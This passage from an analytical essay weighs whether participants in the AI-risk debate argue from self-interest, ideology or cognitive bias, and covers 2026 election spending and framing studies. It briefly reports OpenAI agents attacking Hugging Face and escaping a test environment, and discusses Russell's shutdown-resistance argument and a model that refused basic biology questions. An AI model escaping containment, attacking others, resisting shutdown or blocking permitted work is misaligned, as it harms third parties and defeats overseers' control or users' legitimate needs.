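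Jensen Huang's interest is simpler, because Nvidia earns more when its customers build more. For about two decades Nvidia mainly made graphics chips for video games, and Huang wasn't then known for opinions about the dangers of AI. If sales determine what he says, he should oppose anything that reduces chip purchases, and so far he has. He has rejected a slowdown and called American limits on chip exports to China a failure. If he ever supported a rule that cost Nvidia a lot of money, that would be strong evidence against the charge.

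Huang's argument that safety is an engineering problem still needs an answer. Engineers have made cars and aircraft far safer while improving them in other ways, and a company that sells a dangerous product can expect to lose customers. But this incentive is weaker when someone else suffers the damage, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Cars and aircraft also became safer under strict laws.

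Yann LeCun has the most informative record of the three. In 2013, before he joined Facebook, he complained that hype had repeatedly killed AI research. His dislike of inflated claims therefore predates his stake, though the complaint is weak evidence of his view of the danger. From 2022 he argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Facebook's parent company, Meta, was spending heavily on them. His present company is developing an alternative to language models, so he now profits from an opinion that was awkward for his previous employer.

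In a 2019 article setting out LeCun's main argument about AI's dangers, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine could resist being switched off without any such wish, since a robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it has been switched off. LeCun thinks engineers can build in objectives that prevent this. Whether they can do so reliably is a question whose answer could change someone's mind about the larger dispute, and knowing that LeCun owns shares doesn't help to answer it.

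### Campaigners and their donors

Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, accused people who raise the alarm of following a familiar pattern of stoking fear, expanding the government and passing money and power to their friends. He also objected that AI companies would fund the proposed outside regulator. His own remedy is to make the companies liable for harm. Lina Khan, who was appointed by a Democratic president, wants something similar, although Strom blames Democrats for the panic.

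The charge that safety groups serve a particular company has some basis in their funding. Two of the largest donors to work on AI risk, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives mainly through an organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, funds grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

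A reader can test how much this matters by looking at what the groups ask for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Tallinn has supported for years, wants an international ban on building superintelligence. Such a ban would probably destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares, so MIRI's position is hard to explain as an attempt to help Anthropic or its investors. A group that asks only for the audits Anthropic already accepts may be just as independent, but its requests don't provide similar evidence of that.

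OpenAI suspected a different donor, Elon Musk, of funding its critics. Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure, and in 2025 OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. One was Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws and had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Others included the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, a small watchdog.

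Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was reasonable to ask who was funding a group that had taken Musk's side in court. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, publicly disagreed with the company, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

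Encode and The Midas Project both said that Musk did not fund them, and OpenAI did not publish evidence that he did. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million, but that was in 2015 and publicly known. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in tokens worth about $665 million at the time. Filing a brief on Musk's side shows a shared aim in one lawsuit, but it is weak evidence of shared funding. The public record therefore confirms an old link between Musk and one of these groups, but not that he was behind the criticism of OpenAI.

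Claims that campaigners make a good living from raising alarm are easier to check. American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, which lists what they pay their officers, directors and best-paid employees. Anyone who says a campaigner is getting rich should be able to name the organisation, the year and the amount. The returns can appear almost a year after the period they cover, so most salaries for 2026 won't be public until well into 2027. AI companies don't have to publish such figures for most of their staff, so campaigners' pay looks more suspicious simply because it is public.

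Even a high salary has to be compared with what the person could earn elsewhere. A programmer at a safety charity who could get even an entry-level job at Anthropic is probably giving up money, whereas a charity director with no technical skills may have no better offer and so have a strong interest in keeping donations coming.

MIRI's history is also hard to reconcile with a wish for easy money. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and only later concluded that this could kill everyone. In 2024 the institute announced that research on alignment, its own speciality, was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. A research group protecting its grants would normally claim to be making progress. This is some evidence against a financial motive, but it isn't conclusive, because despair might attract donations too.

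Some critics attribute the alarm to ideology instead, usually effective altruism. That movement shaped many of the people and institutions involved. But in October 2025 Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden, both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being. Neither is an effective altruist, so their signatures show that people can share this opinion without sharing the rest of the ideology. They don't show that the two reached it independently of the movement, because the Future of Life Institute, which has ties to the movement, organised the statement.

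### Academics, artists and writers

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of professors and students associated with a Boston University laboratory, made this charge against their own profession. They argue that AI threatens the income and status of intellectuals and artists, who therefore accept weak arguments against it. Critics can find these arguments ready-made in what the philosopher Dan Williams calls a marketplace of rationalisations, where writers earn attention by telling people what they want to hear. Kumar and colleagues then examine three of the arguments on their merits.

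Some critics argue that language models make things up and are therefore useless for serious work. Kumar and colleagues answer that users should compare a model with the help actually available to them, which is rarely the world's leading expert. They add that many critics have used only models several years old. They accept that errors matter more when the stakes are high and that letting a model do one's thinking is harmful. Their case is strongest for answers that a user can check, such as advice on fixing software.

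Kumar and colleagues answer the environmental argument with arithmetic. A text query produces roughly 1–3 grams of carbon dioxide, and a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms, compared with the average American's total of 14 tonnes. These figures imply only 10 to 30 queries a day, which fits a person chatting but not an agent that works for hours and calls the model thousands of times. A new data centre can also strain a town's grid even if the average user's emissions are small. Kumar and colleagues consider the industry's growth a more serious worry than its current use. They also cite an International Energy Agency forecast that AI will save three to four times the emissions its data centres produce.

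They are less certain about the third argument, that training on creative work without permission is theft. They reply that models transform what they learn, that artists have always learned by imitation, and that creators may deserve licence fees but not a veto.

People who accuse AI's critics of motivated reasoning also find their best evidence in the copyright dispute. The philosopher Richard Chappell observed that intellectuals used to defend remixes, fan fiction and Sci-Hub, a website that distributes research papers without permission, and regarded companies with strict views on copyright as villains. One would expect people protecting their income to abandon a principle just when it starts to cost them money. However, someone could consistently tolerate fans who copy for pleasure and object to a trillion-dollar company that copies to compete. The illustrators who object to AI today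 also may not be the people who defended file sharing in 2000. To show that self-interest changed anyone's mind, an accuser would need to follow the same individuals over time.

Self-interest may well explain why some academics repeat a bad statistic, but it can't explain most of the opposition to AI. If critics were protecting their livelihoods, criticism should be strongest among those with the most to lose. Yet many programmers use AI eagerly, even though it threatens their work as much as anyone's. Most Americans don't write or draw for a living, but 70% opposed data centres in their area in a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center.

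Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers have an obvious interest, but they also know more about the job than almost anyone. Similarly, a teacher who says students have stopped doing their own reading is reporting something an AI company can't easily observe.

### Money in the 2026 elections

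All these suspicions came up in the campaign for the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated. Most of the figures below come from the tracker's pages on them (Citation Needed, *Leading the Future*; Citation Needed, *Public First*). The figures for Public First's spending date from before the election, so they are minimums.

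| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the parent group, not for elections; Anthropic staff, $3.2 million to a super PAC |
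| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | At least $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |
| Share spent supporting Democrats | 28%, plus 22% opposing them | 67% |
| Share spent supporting Republicans | 50% | 28%, plus 4% opposing them |

Totals for money raised are less reliable. The tracker records $80.8 million for Leading the Future, but *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts gifts from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders at $125 million, which is $50 million more than the tracker lists. The two founders gave exactly $50 million, so somebody may have counted their gifts twice,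 under their own names and their firm's, or the firm may have given separately. A political group also benefits from appearing rich, because legislators who fear its money may give in before it spends any.

Public First's funding is harder to trace because its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given only $20 million by then. If both figures are right, about $60 million came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify. Leading the Future has a similar affiliate, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors either.

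Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift in July and stated that neither gift could be used to influence a candidate's election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the restriction surprised people who had assumed the opposite. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a gift that covers a group's education budget frees its unrestricted money for campaigning. Public First's spokesman did not say how much of its money could go to elections.

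The fiercest contest was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future opposed him but supported the act once New York's governor had secured a weaker version. That support is evidence against the idea that the network opposes every rule, though a group that expects some law to pass has good reason to prefer a mild one. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

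After June, the money mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The main exception for Leading the Future was South Carolina, where its committees spent about $5 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Backing candidates who are sure to win does earn a group goodwill and a good record. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's side won 86 of 93 races, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

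The advertisements reveal even less about what the donors think of AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online campaigns and found that many never mention it. Leading the Future's money funded advertisements that praised one Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA". Public First's committees also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. Both sides were using strategic arguments, and voters could not have learned from the advertisements why anyone had paid for them.

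Large donations show that donors care who writes the rules, but not why. An investor who believes that regulation will cause deaths and one who fears only for his returns would both donate, so the donation barely helps to distinguish between the two motives. The same is true of donations from people at Anthropic. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and a member of the company's technical staff gave $999,900. Donors who fear a catastrophe and shareholders who want rules that suit their company would both give like this.

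Smaller gifts from many people are slightly more informative. Transformer lists 80 contributions from Anthropic employees to Bores's own campaign, totaling $263,000. That looks more like shared conviction than company strategy, although colleagues influence each other and many hold shares. A gift that threatened the donor's own wealth, such as an Anthropic employee funding a campaign to ban superintelligence, would be far better evidence of conviction.

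A decision to stop donating is also ambiguous evidence of what the donor believes. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, because the matter had become "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal messages to attribute the decision to pressure from employees. Brockman may have backed out because donating caused too much trouble, without changing his opinion of regulation.

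### What would count for or against each charge

| Group | Alleged motive | Would support the charge | Would count against it | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Returns from fast, lightly regulated growth | Opposing rules that burden only large companies, while invested in those companies | Backing a rule that lowers the value of their holdings | Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million to a network that wants light regulation; their optimism about technology is as old as their stake in it |
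| Chip makers | Chip sales | Opposing every limit that reduces purchases | Supporting a limit that costs them sales | Huang has opposed both a slowdown and export limits |
| Yann LeCun | The value of his company | Becoming less worried, or more critical of language models, once he profited from it | Holding the same opinion when it was awkward for his employer | He criticised language models while Meta was investing in them |
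| Campaigners and safety researchers | Salaries, donors, a friendly company or an ideology | Sparing the companies that donors own; pay well above what they could earn elsewhere | Asking for rules that would hurt their donors | Major donors invested in Anthropic, but MIRI wants a ban that would hurt it; the subpoenas produced no public evidence that Musk paid Encode or The Midas Project |
| Academics, artists and writers | Income and status | The same person changing principles when AI threatens their work | Equally strong criticism from people with nothing to lose | Some popular arguments are weak; opposition extends far beyond these professions |
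| Election donors on both sides | Rules that favour their own companies | Private messages that discuss profit and not safety or progress | Giving to causes that would reduce their own wealth | Both networks hide some donors and run advertisements that don't mention AI |

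## Deciding why someone dismisses AI's benefits

Many people who want AI slowed down hardly mention the cures and higher incomes it might bring, and some mention them only to call them hype. They may be making an error, for example because they have never thought about the patients who would die during a delay. They may be arguing strategically, keeping quiet about benefits that would weaken their case with a particular audience. Or they may have weighed the benefits and found them smaller, further off or less important than the dangers. Information may correct an error. If the argument is strategic, the listener first has to find out the speaker's real reason. Someone who has already weighed the benefits will change their mind only for a better argument.

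### A way to sort dismissals

1. Write down exactly what the speaker rejects. "AI won't cure cancer" could mean that AI will never help doctors, that no cure will arrive within ten years, or that a cure doesn't require more powerful models than today's. AI could make mammograms more accurate, for example, but as Demsas (2026) notes in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, that isn't what everyone means by curing cancer.
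2. Find the longest thing the speaker has written or said on the subject. If it describes the benefit in terms that its supporters would accept and then answers them, the speaker probably holds a considered position, which may still be wrong. Silence in a short interview proves very little.
3. If the speaker has never discussed the benefit, remind them of it and see what happens. People who change their minds had probably overlooked it.
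4. If the speaker concedes the benefit but keeps the same opinion, ask what would change it. When refuting the stated objection would make no difference, the objection is not the speaker's main reason and may be a strategic argument.
5. Put an ally's words through the same steps.

A listener learns more from reminding someone of AI's benefits if that person changes their mind than if they don't. Suppose 1,000 people call for a pause without mentioning any benefits. Of these, 500 have overlooked the benefits, 200 are hiding them and 300 have weighed them. After a reminder, 40% of those who had overlooked the benefits change their minds, as do 5% of everyone else. That makes 225 people, 89% of whom had overlooked the benefits. But so had 300 of the 775 who keep their opinion, so an unchanged opinion lowers the probability of an oversight only from 50% to 39%. These figures are invented, but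 the same imbalance will appear whenever most people keep their opinions.

### Overlooking what a choice rules out

Opportunity cost neglect is the failure to consider what a choice makes impossible. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues ran the main experiment on it, reported in *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009). They asked 150 students whether they would pay $14.99 for a video they had long wanted. Some chose between buying it and not buying it. For others, the option not to buy read "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases". This reminder cut the share who would buy from 75% to 55%, although the students presumably all knew they could spend the money on something else.

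A similar reminder seemed to work with real money. Eighty-eight students who had just earned $10 chose between a $10 metal mug and a $3.99 ceramic one. The share choosing the cheaper mug rose from 40% to 60% when the description mentioned the $6.01 they would have left. Thinking harder did not replace the reminder. In another experiment, some students listed the pros and cons of two stereos before choosing one, and the reminder affected them about as much as it affected students who simply chose. Without a reminder, only 13% of the lists mentioned anything else the money could buy.

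Later studies found a much weaker effect. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments with 12,093 participants. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.16 without the original experiments, which had reported between 0.45 and 0.85. At 0.16, the reminder about the video would have cut the share of buyers from 75% to about 69%. Only a few of the experiments concerned public policy. One found no neglect, one found a moderate amount and one found a lot.

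Most people who argue for slowing AI without mentioning the cures it could bring would probably hold the same opinion after hearing about them. People on the other side can also overlook things. For example, an investor who imagines the cures may not think about what governments and hospitals could do with two more years to prepare.

### Treating harm from action as worse

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who wanted only to minimise deaths would accept up to 9 in 10,000, but the average answer was about 5.5 for the participant's own child and 5.75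 for a law requiring vaccination.

Participants accepted more deaths, about 7, when a vaccine killed nobody but sometimes failed to prevent the flu. They accepted fewer when they learned that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine and that no available test could identify them. The average for their own child then fell to 4.35, although the overall risk was the same. People seem to hold back when they notice that information is missing, even if waiting won't supply it. Someone who wants to delay AI until researchers understand it better should therefore be able to say what the researchers would learn in the meantime.

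Ritov and Baron add that most participants in such studies show no bias, so a minority with very low limits pulls the average down. Real decisions show a similar pattern. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues sent questionnaires to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who had not vaccinated their children were more willing to accept deaths from disease than deaths from vaccination. This doesn't prove that the bias determined their choice, because they may also have had different beliefs about how dangerous the vaccine was.

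*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and there was some sign that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

In the AI debate, omission bias could make deaths caused by AI seem worse than an equal number of deaths from diseases that AI would have cured. But the effect depends on who is deciding. An engineer with this bias would be cautious about building a dangerous model, because building it is an action. A legislator with the same bias would be permissive, because passing a law that delays a cure is an action and leaving companies alone is not. Ritov and Baron also mention evidence that people in positions of responsibility can have the opposite bias and prefer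 to act, so we can't assume that omission bias always favours slowing AI down.

People can also reasonably treat the two kinds of death differently, because AI companies didn't cause cancer but would be imposing the risk of a catastrophe on people who never agreed to it. Ritov and Baron answer that everyone should prefer whichever option gives them the lower chance of dying. That works well for their vaccine, which puts the same children at risk as the flu, with known probabilities, but less well for AI, since nobody knows the probabilities and a healthy 20-year-old has less to gain from a cancer cure than a sick 70-year-old.

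### Preferring things as they are

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current one. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser first demonstrated it in experiments in 1988. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 scenarios with two groups of Americans, of 311 and 316 people. In one scenario, participants divided a budget between safer cars and safer highways. Some saw four neutral options, such as 70% for cars and 30% for highways. Others saw one of the four presented as the current division and the rest as changes to it. In the group of 311, the odds of choosing a given division were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the current one as when it was a change.

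The replication also found the bias in choices about investments and job offers, but not consistently in choices about the colour of a car that the participant had ordered. Changing the colour only requires telling the dealer, and the result is certain. A new job may bring drawbacks that participants could imagine even if the scenario didn't mention them. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be ordinary caution. Ritov and Baron also ran experiments to test whether people were reluctant to change the status quo or reluctant to act, and found that the reluctance came from having to act.

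It's hard to say what the status quo is when AI keeps changing. A freeze on AI development would preserve the abilities of today's models but end today's rapid progress. Letting companies continue developing AI would preserve that progress and might change almost everything else. A person who likes things as they are could reasonably support either policy.

### Disliking the whole technology

People who use the affect heuristic rely on their general feeling about something instead of judging its risks and benefits separately. If they dislike a technology, they rate its risks high and its benefits low. To test this, Melissa Finucane and colleagues, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), gave people short passages that described either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives as high or low. The passages also tended to change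 people's ratings of whichever one they left out. For example, people who read that a technology was very useful tended to think it less risky. In another experiment, time pressure strengthened the link between low perceived risk and high perceived benefit, as one would expect if people were relying on a quick feeling.

Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment with the passages in two larger studies, published in 2022. They again found that people who rated risks high rated benefits low, except that telling people a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it riskier.

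A critic who calls AI useless, dangerous, ugly and bad for the climate may have reached all four conclusions from one feeling. But some of them can go together for good reasons, because a system that makes many mistakes is both less useful and more dangerous. A listener can ask the critic to name one thing that AI does well, or ask an enthusiast to name a danger that worries them. Many AI researchers could easily answer both questions, since hope and fear were both common in the 2023 survey described earlier.

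### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which discusses whether people should use technology to raise human intelligence. Under their test, someone who thinks that either increasing or decreasing a quantity would be bad should be able to explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view.

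Suppose a government proposes to halve the speed of AI progress and a critic objects that patients would die waiting. Asking the critic whether doubling the speed would be better tests for attachment to the present speed. A critic who says yes isn't attached to it, and neither is a campaigner who wants it halved. Only people who reject both changes have to explain why competition between a handful of companies has produced roughly the best speed for humanity.

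Similarly, a campaigner who wants to freeze AI at its present level of ability can be asked whether they would also give up the models released in the past two years. If not, they need a reason to stop at this level. They could answer that people already know how to live with today's models, while stronger ones might escape control. That is a good answer if the evidence supports it, but a campaigner who would have said the same about weaker models two years ago should explain what has changed.

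Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test adds a second change, which undoes the first. Suppose someone opposes any deliberate slowdown of AI. When a new algorithm is about to make AI progress 30% faster, they support a tax on computing that keeps progress at its old speed. A year later the algorithm stops speeding up progress, so keeping the tax would make AI advance more slowly than it did before the algorithm. Wanting to repeal the tax would at least be consistent with their earlier view. But if they want to keep it, they now prefer the slower speed they used to oppose, which suggests that they had opposed it mainly because it was a change.

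Something like the first half of this story happened in 2026, when AI progress sped up. People who were content with the pace of 2025 but call a return to it reckless should be able to explain why the faster pace is better.

Rejecting both changes can still be reasonable:

- Change has costs. Slowing AI would require inspectors, new laws and agreements with rival countries, and some expensive data centres might stand idle. These costs can outweigh a small improvement. But they are mostly temporary, while a better speed would bring benefits every year. Xiao and colleagues also note that the original experiments found status quo bias even though their scenarios ruled out such costs.
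- Some mistakes are irreversible. A government can lift a pause, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to reject faster progress, especially if researchers expect to learn a lot soon. It doesn't show that the present speed is slow enough, though, and people who die while waiting for a cure don't come back either.
- The status quo may have earned some trust. An arrangement that many people have lived with has probably passed some kind of inspection. In the case of human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord considered the possibility that evolution had already found a good balance. Nothing comparable has tuned the speed of AI. Competition rewards companies for pleasing customers and investors, and leaves out much of the harm and benefit to everyone else.

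### Signs that someone is leaving the benefits out on purpose

Private statements that contradict public ones are the best evidence that a dismissal is strategic. A campaigner might tell colleagues that AI will probably cure several diseases within a decade but tell voters that the cures are a fairy tale. Jacob Coxon described a similar gap in talk about AI's dangers when he said that AI executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. Such evidence is rare because people seldom publish messages that embarrass them.

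Conceding the benefits only when asked is weaker evidence that a speaker left them out strategically. Someone who opposes fast AI development after careful thought would concede them too, and nobody can fit everything into a 30-second advertisement. The speaker's reason for the omission is more informative. Lack of time is an ordinary excuse, but a speaker who says "people stop worrying when I mention cures" is admitting to a strategy.

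People sometimes argue explicitly for leaving the benefits out, for instance in a memo telling a campaign's volunteers not to discuss medicine. Campaigns test their messages on voters and have good reason to drop the ones that fail. But wanting to persuade the public isn't enough to show concealment. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, says in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that she is interested in conveying the costs of unchecked AI development to the general public. She is choosing what to emphasise, and she explains why in a public post.

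### Two considered positions

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has more to gain from a cancer cure than most people. She carries a mutation that greatly increases her risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and her mother developed breast cancer at 45. When The Atlantic published her essay *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in June 2026, she was 35 and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Dario Amodei mentored her when she was a student hoping to use AI to detect cancer. He now predicts that AI could reduce cancer deaths by as much as 95%, but she wrote that she hoped "in my heart of hearts" that OpenAI's next model would be a disappointment.

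Pierson doubted that AI would cure cancer soon. AI learns fastest where it can experiment freely and see exactly what happens, as in chess, mathematics and programming. Cancer data are limited, trials take time, and researchers may not experiment freely on patients. She also thought that researchers had barely begun to use the AI they already had, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Her students could now use AI to analyse medical data by describing their ideas in plain English.

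Pierson's last reason for not rushing more powerful models was that they would affect far more than medicine, and institutions were not ready for them. Her example was the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Within days the American government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson concluded that she would wait longer for medical advances if the delay gave society time to deal with lost jobs, inequality, surveillance and war.

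Pierson has clearly considered her position. She described the promised benefit in Amodei's terms, said she was certain that AI would contribute to a cure, and argued against her own medical interest. But her sacrifice is smaller than the headline suggests, because she doesn't expect to lose a cure that would otherwise arrive in time for her. Her position would be tested much more if she came to believe that faster AI would probably save her life.

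The main question is how much the need for data and trials holds medicine back. In the discussion of *The costs of caution*, a post about what medicine would lose if AI were delayed, one reader points out that the Covid vaccine was quick to design but took far longer to test, make and distribute. The reply is that such bottlenecks would slow things down, but medicine could still leap forward by a century.

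Grace thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding a stop that goes too far, because "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She adds that badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers a similarly small harm. She also thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, and she compares people who fear a stop that long to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters believe.

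Her first claim depends partly on the second, because a permanent stop would lose all of AI's future benefits. The history of nuclear power gives some reason for doubt. After the 1970s, American utilities started hardly any new reactors for decades, even though people still knew how useful electricity was. Everyone who died during a 30-year delay would also miss the benefits it postponed, so the loss is minuscule only to someone who gives a lot of weight to future generations or thinks the risk of catastrophe is high. Bad rules could also move development to less careful companies or countries, which would be worse than slowing it down. Grace's position needs answers to these objections, but they don't show that she overlooked the benefits. She directly addressed the fear of losing them and admitted that she might be missing something.

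### People who dismiss the risks

The same steps apply to people who dismiss the dangers. They may think AI is safe because they like it (the affect heuristic), overlook the danger because they can't picture it, or keep quiet because their employer sells AI. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* illustrates several such reasons with invented characters, including a manager who avoids thinking about extinction because AI will pay for his family's new house. It acknowledges that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk. But it reports no experiments, and someone could write an equally plausible list of reasons why people enjoy predicting the end of the world.

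Taking the first step carefully often shows that a person has dismissed less than it seems. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called the ten days of debate after Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible", but he also called anxiety about AI rational. He was criticising how people talked about the danger, which someone can do while taking the danger seriously.

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, is a harder case. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he distinguished intelligence from the wish to dominate, as Yann LeCun does, and added that engineers able to build a superintelligence wouldn't be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that such debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and that he had mainly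 contributed reasonable arguments. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject was "dishonorable". Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which distinguishes between AI safety and AI doom.

Pinker has publicly rejected the argument for doom for at least eight years and has addressed its main steps, so his position is a considered one, even if Alexander is right that Pinker treats his opponents unfairly. His position may still be wrong. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July, which is evidence against the expectation that engineers will keep a system safely contained while they test it.

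A person can also take the danger seriously and still want AI to be developed faster. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay, because so many people could live in the future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that if AI replaced humanity, intelligence from Earth could still spread across the universe. The post says this would be an "absolute disaster" for the eight billion people alive now but would not destroy the vast future on which Bostrom's argument depends. The reply works only if a future of AI systems without humans could be valuable, which many people would deny.

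### Four quotations

The sorting is harder when a speaker mixes a factual claim with an accusation, as two more quotations show. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, asked in the introduction to its podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026) whether "we're being sold a false promise to justify a dangerous race". In *The death of humanity* (2026), an opinion piece for Fortune, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer wrote of the predicted catastrophe that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". The percentages below are rough judgements.

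| Words | What they dismiss | Likeliest explanation | How sure | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace: "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule" | Benefits lost through too much regulation | Considered position | 90% | Private messages in which she calls the lost benefits large |
| Center for Humane Technology: "a false promise to justify a dangerous race" | The promised cancer cure | Considered position | 60% | Evidence that its staff privately expect the cure |
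| Messer: "everyone selling you that story is selling you something" | The risk of catastrophe | Error | 50% | Evidence that he knows of worried people with nothing to sell |
| A commenter on *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*: "the conclusion just sounded silly" | The risk of catastrophe | Error | 90% | An earlier post in which the commenter gave serious reasons |

The Center for Humane Technology acknowledged the benefit in its introduction, explaining that if superintelligence could cure cancer, anyone who slowed it down would in effect be letting people die. Emilia Javorsky, the guest who disputed this, is a physician and may well have weighed the medical evidence. But she works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence, and proof that a cure was possible would probably not persuade the institute to drop its opposition.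 The doubts about a cancer cure are therefore probably sincere but not the main reason for wanting to stop the race, so a strategic argument remains a serious possibility.

Messer's sentence is wrong if he meant it literally, because many academics who fear a catastrophe have nothing to sell. He may have been exaggerating for effect, which would make the sentence a strategic argument. His own rule would also count against him, because he co-founded a company that sells AI software and he promises readers "the most magical age in human history".

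The commenter is the easiest to classify because they admitted to finding the arguments for doom convincing and to having no coherent reply. Even this admission should count as slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because people who have changed sides often describe their old opinion as foolish. People who used to fear AI would probably describe their fear the same way.

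## Finding out what a frame does to an audience

Campaigners who leave cures out of their leaflets and executives who say "pacing" instead of "slowdown" presumably expect these choices to change minds. Researchers can test this by showing different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. In tests of messages about AI so far, changing the facts has usually had more effect than rephrasing them.

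### Same facts or different facts

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known framing experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

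| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will (78%) |

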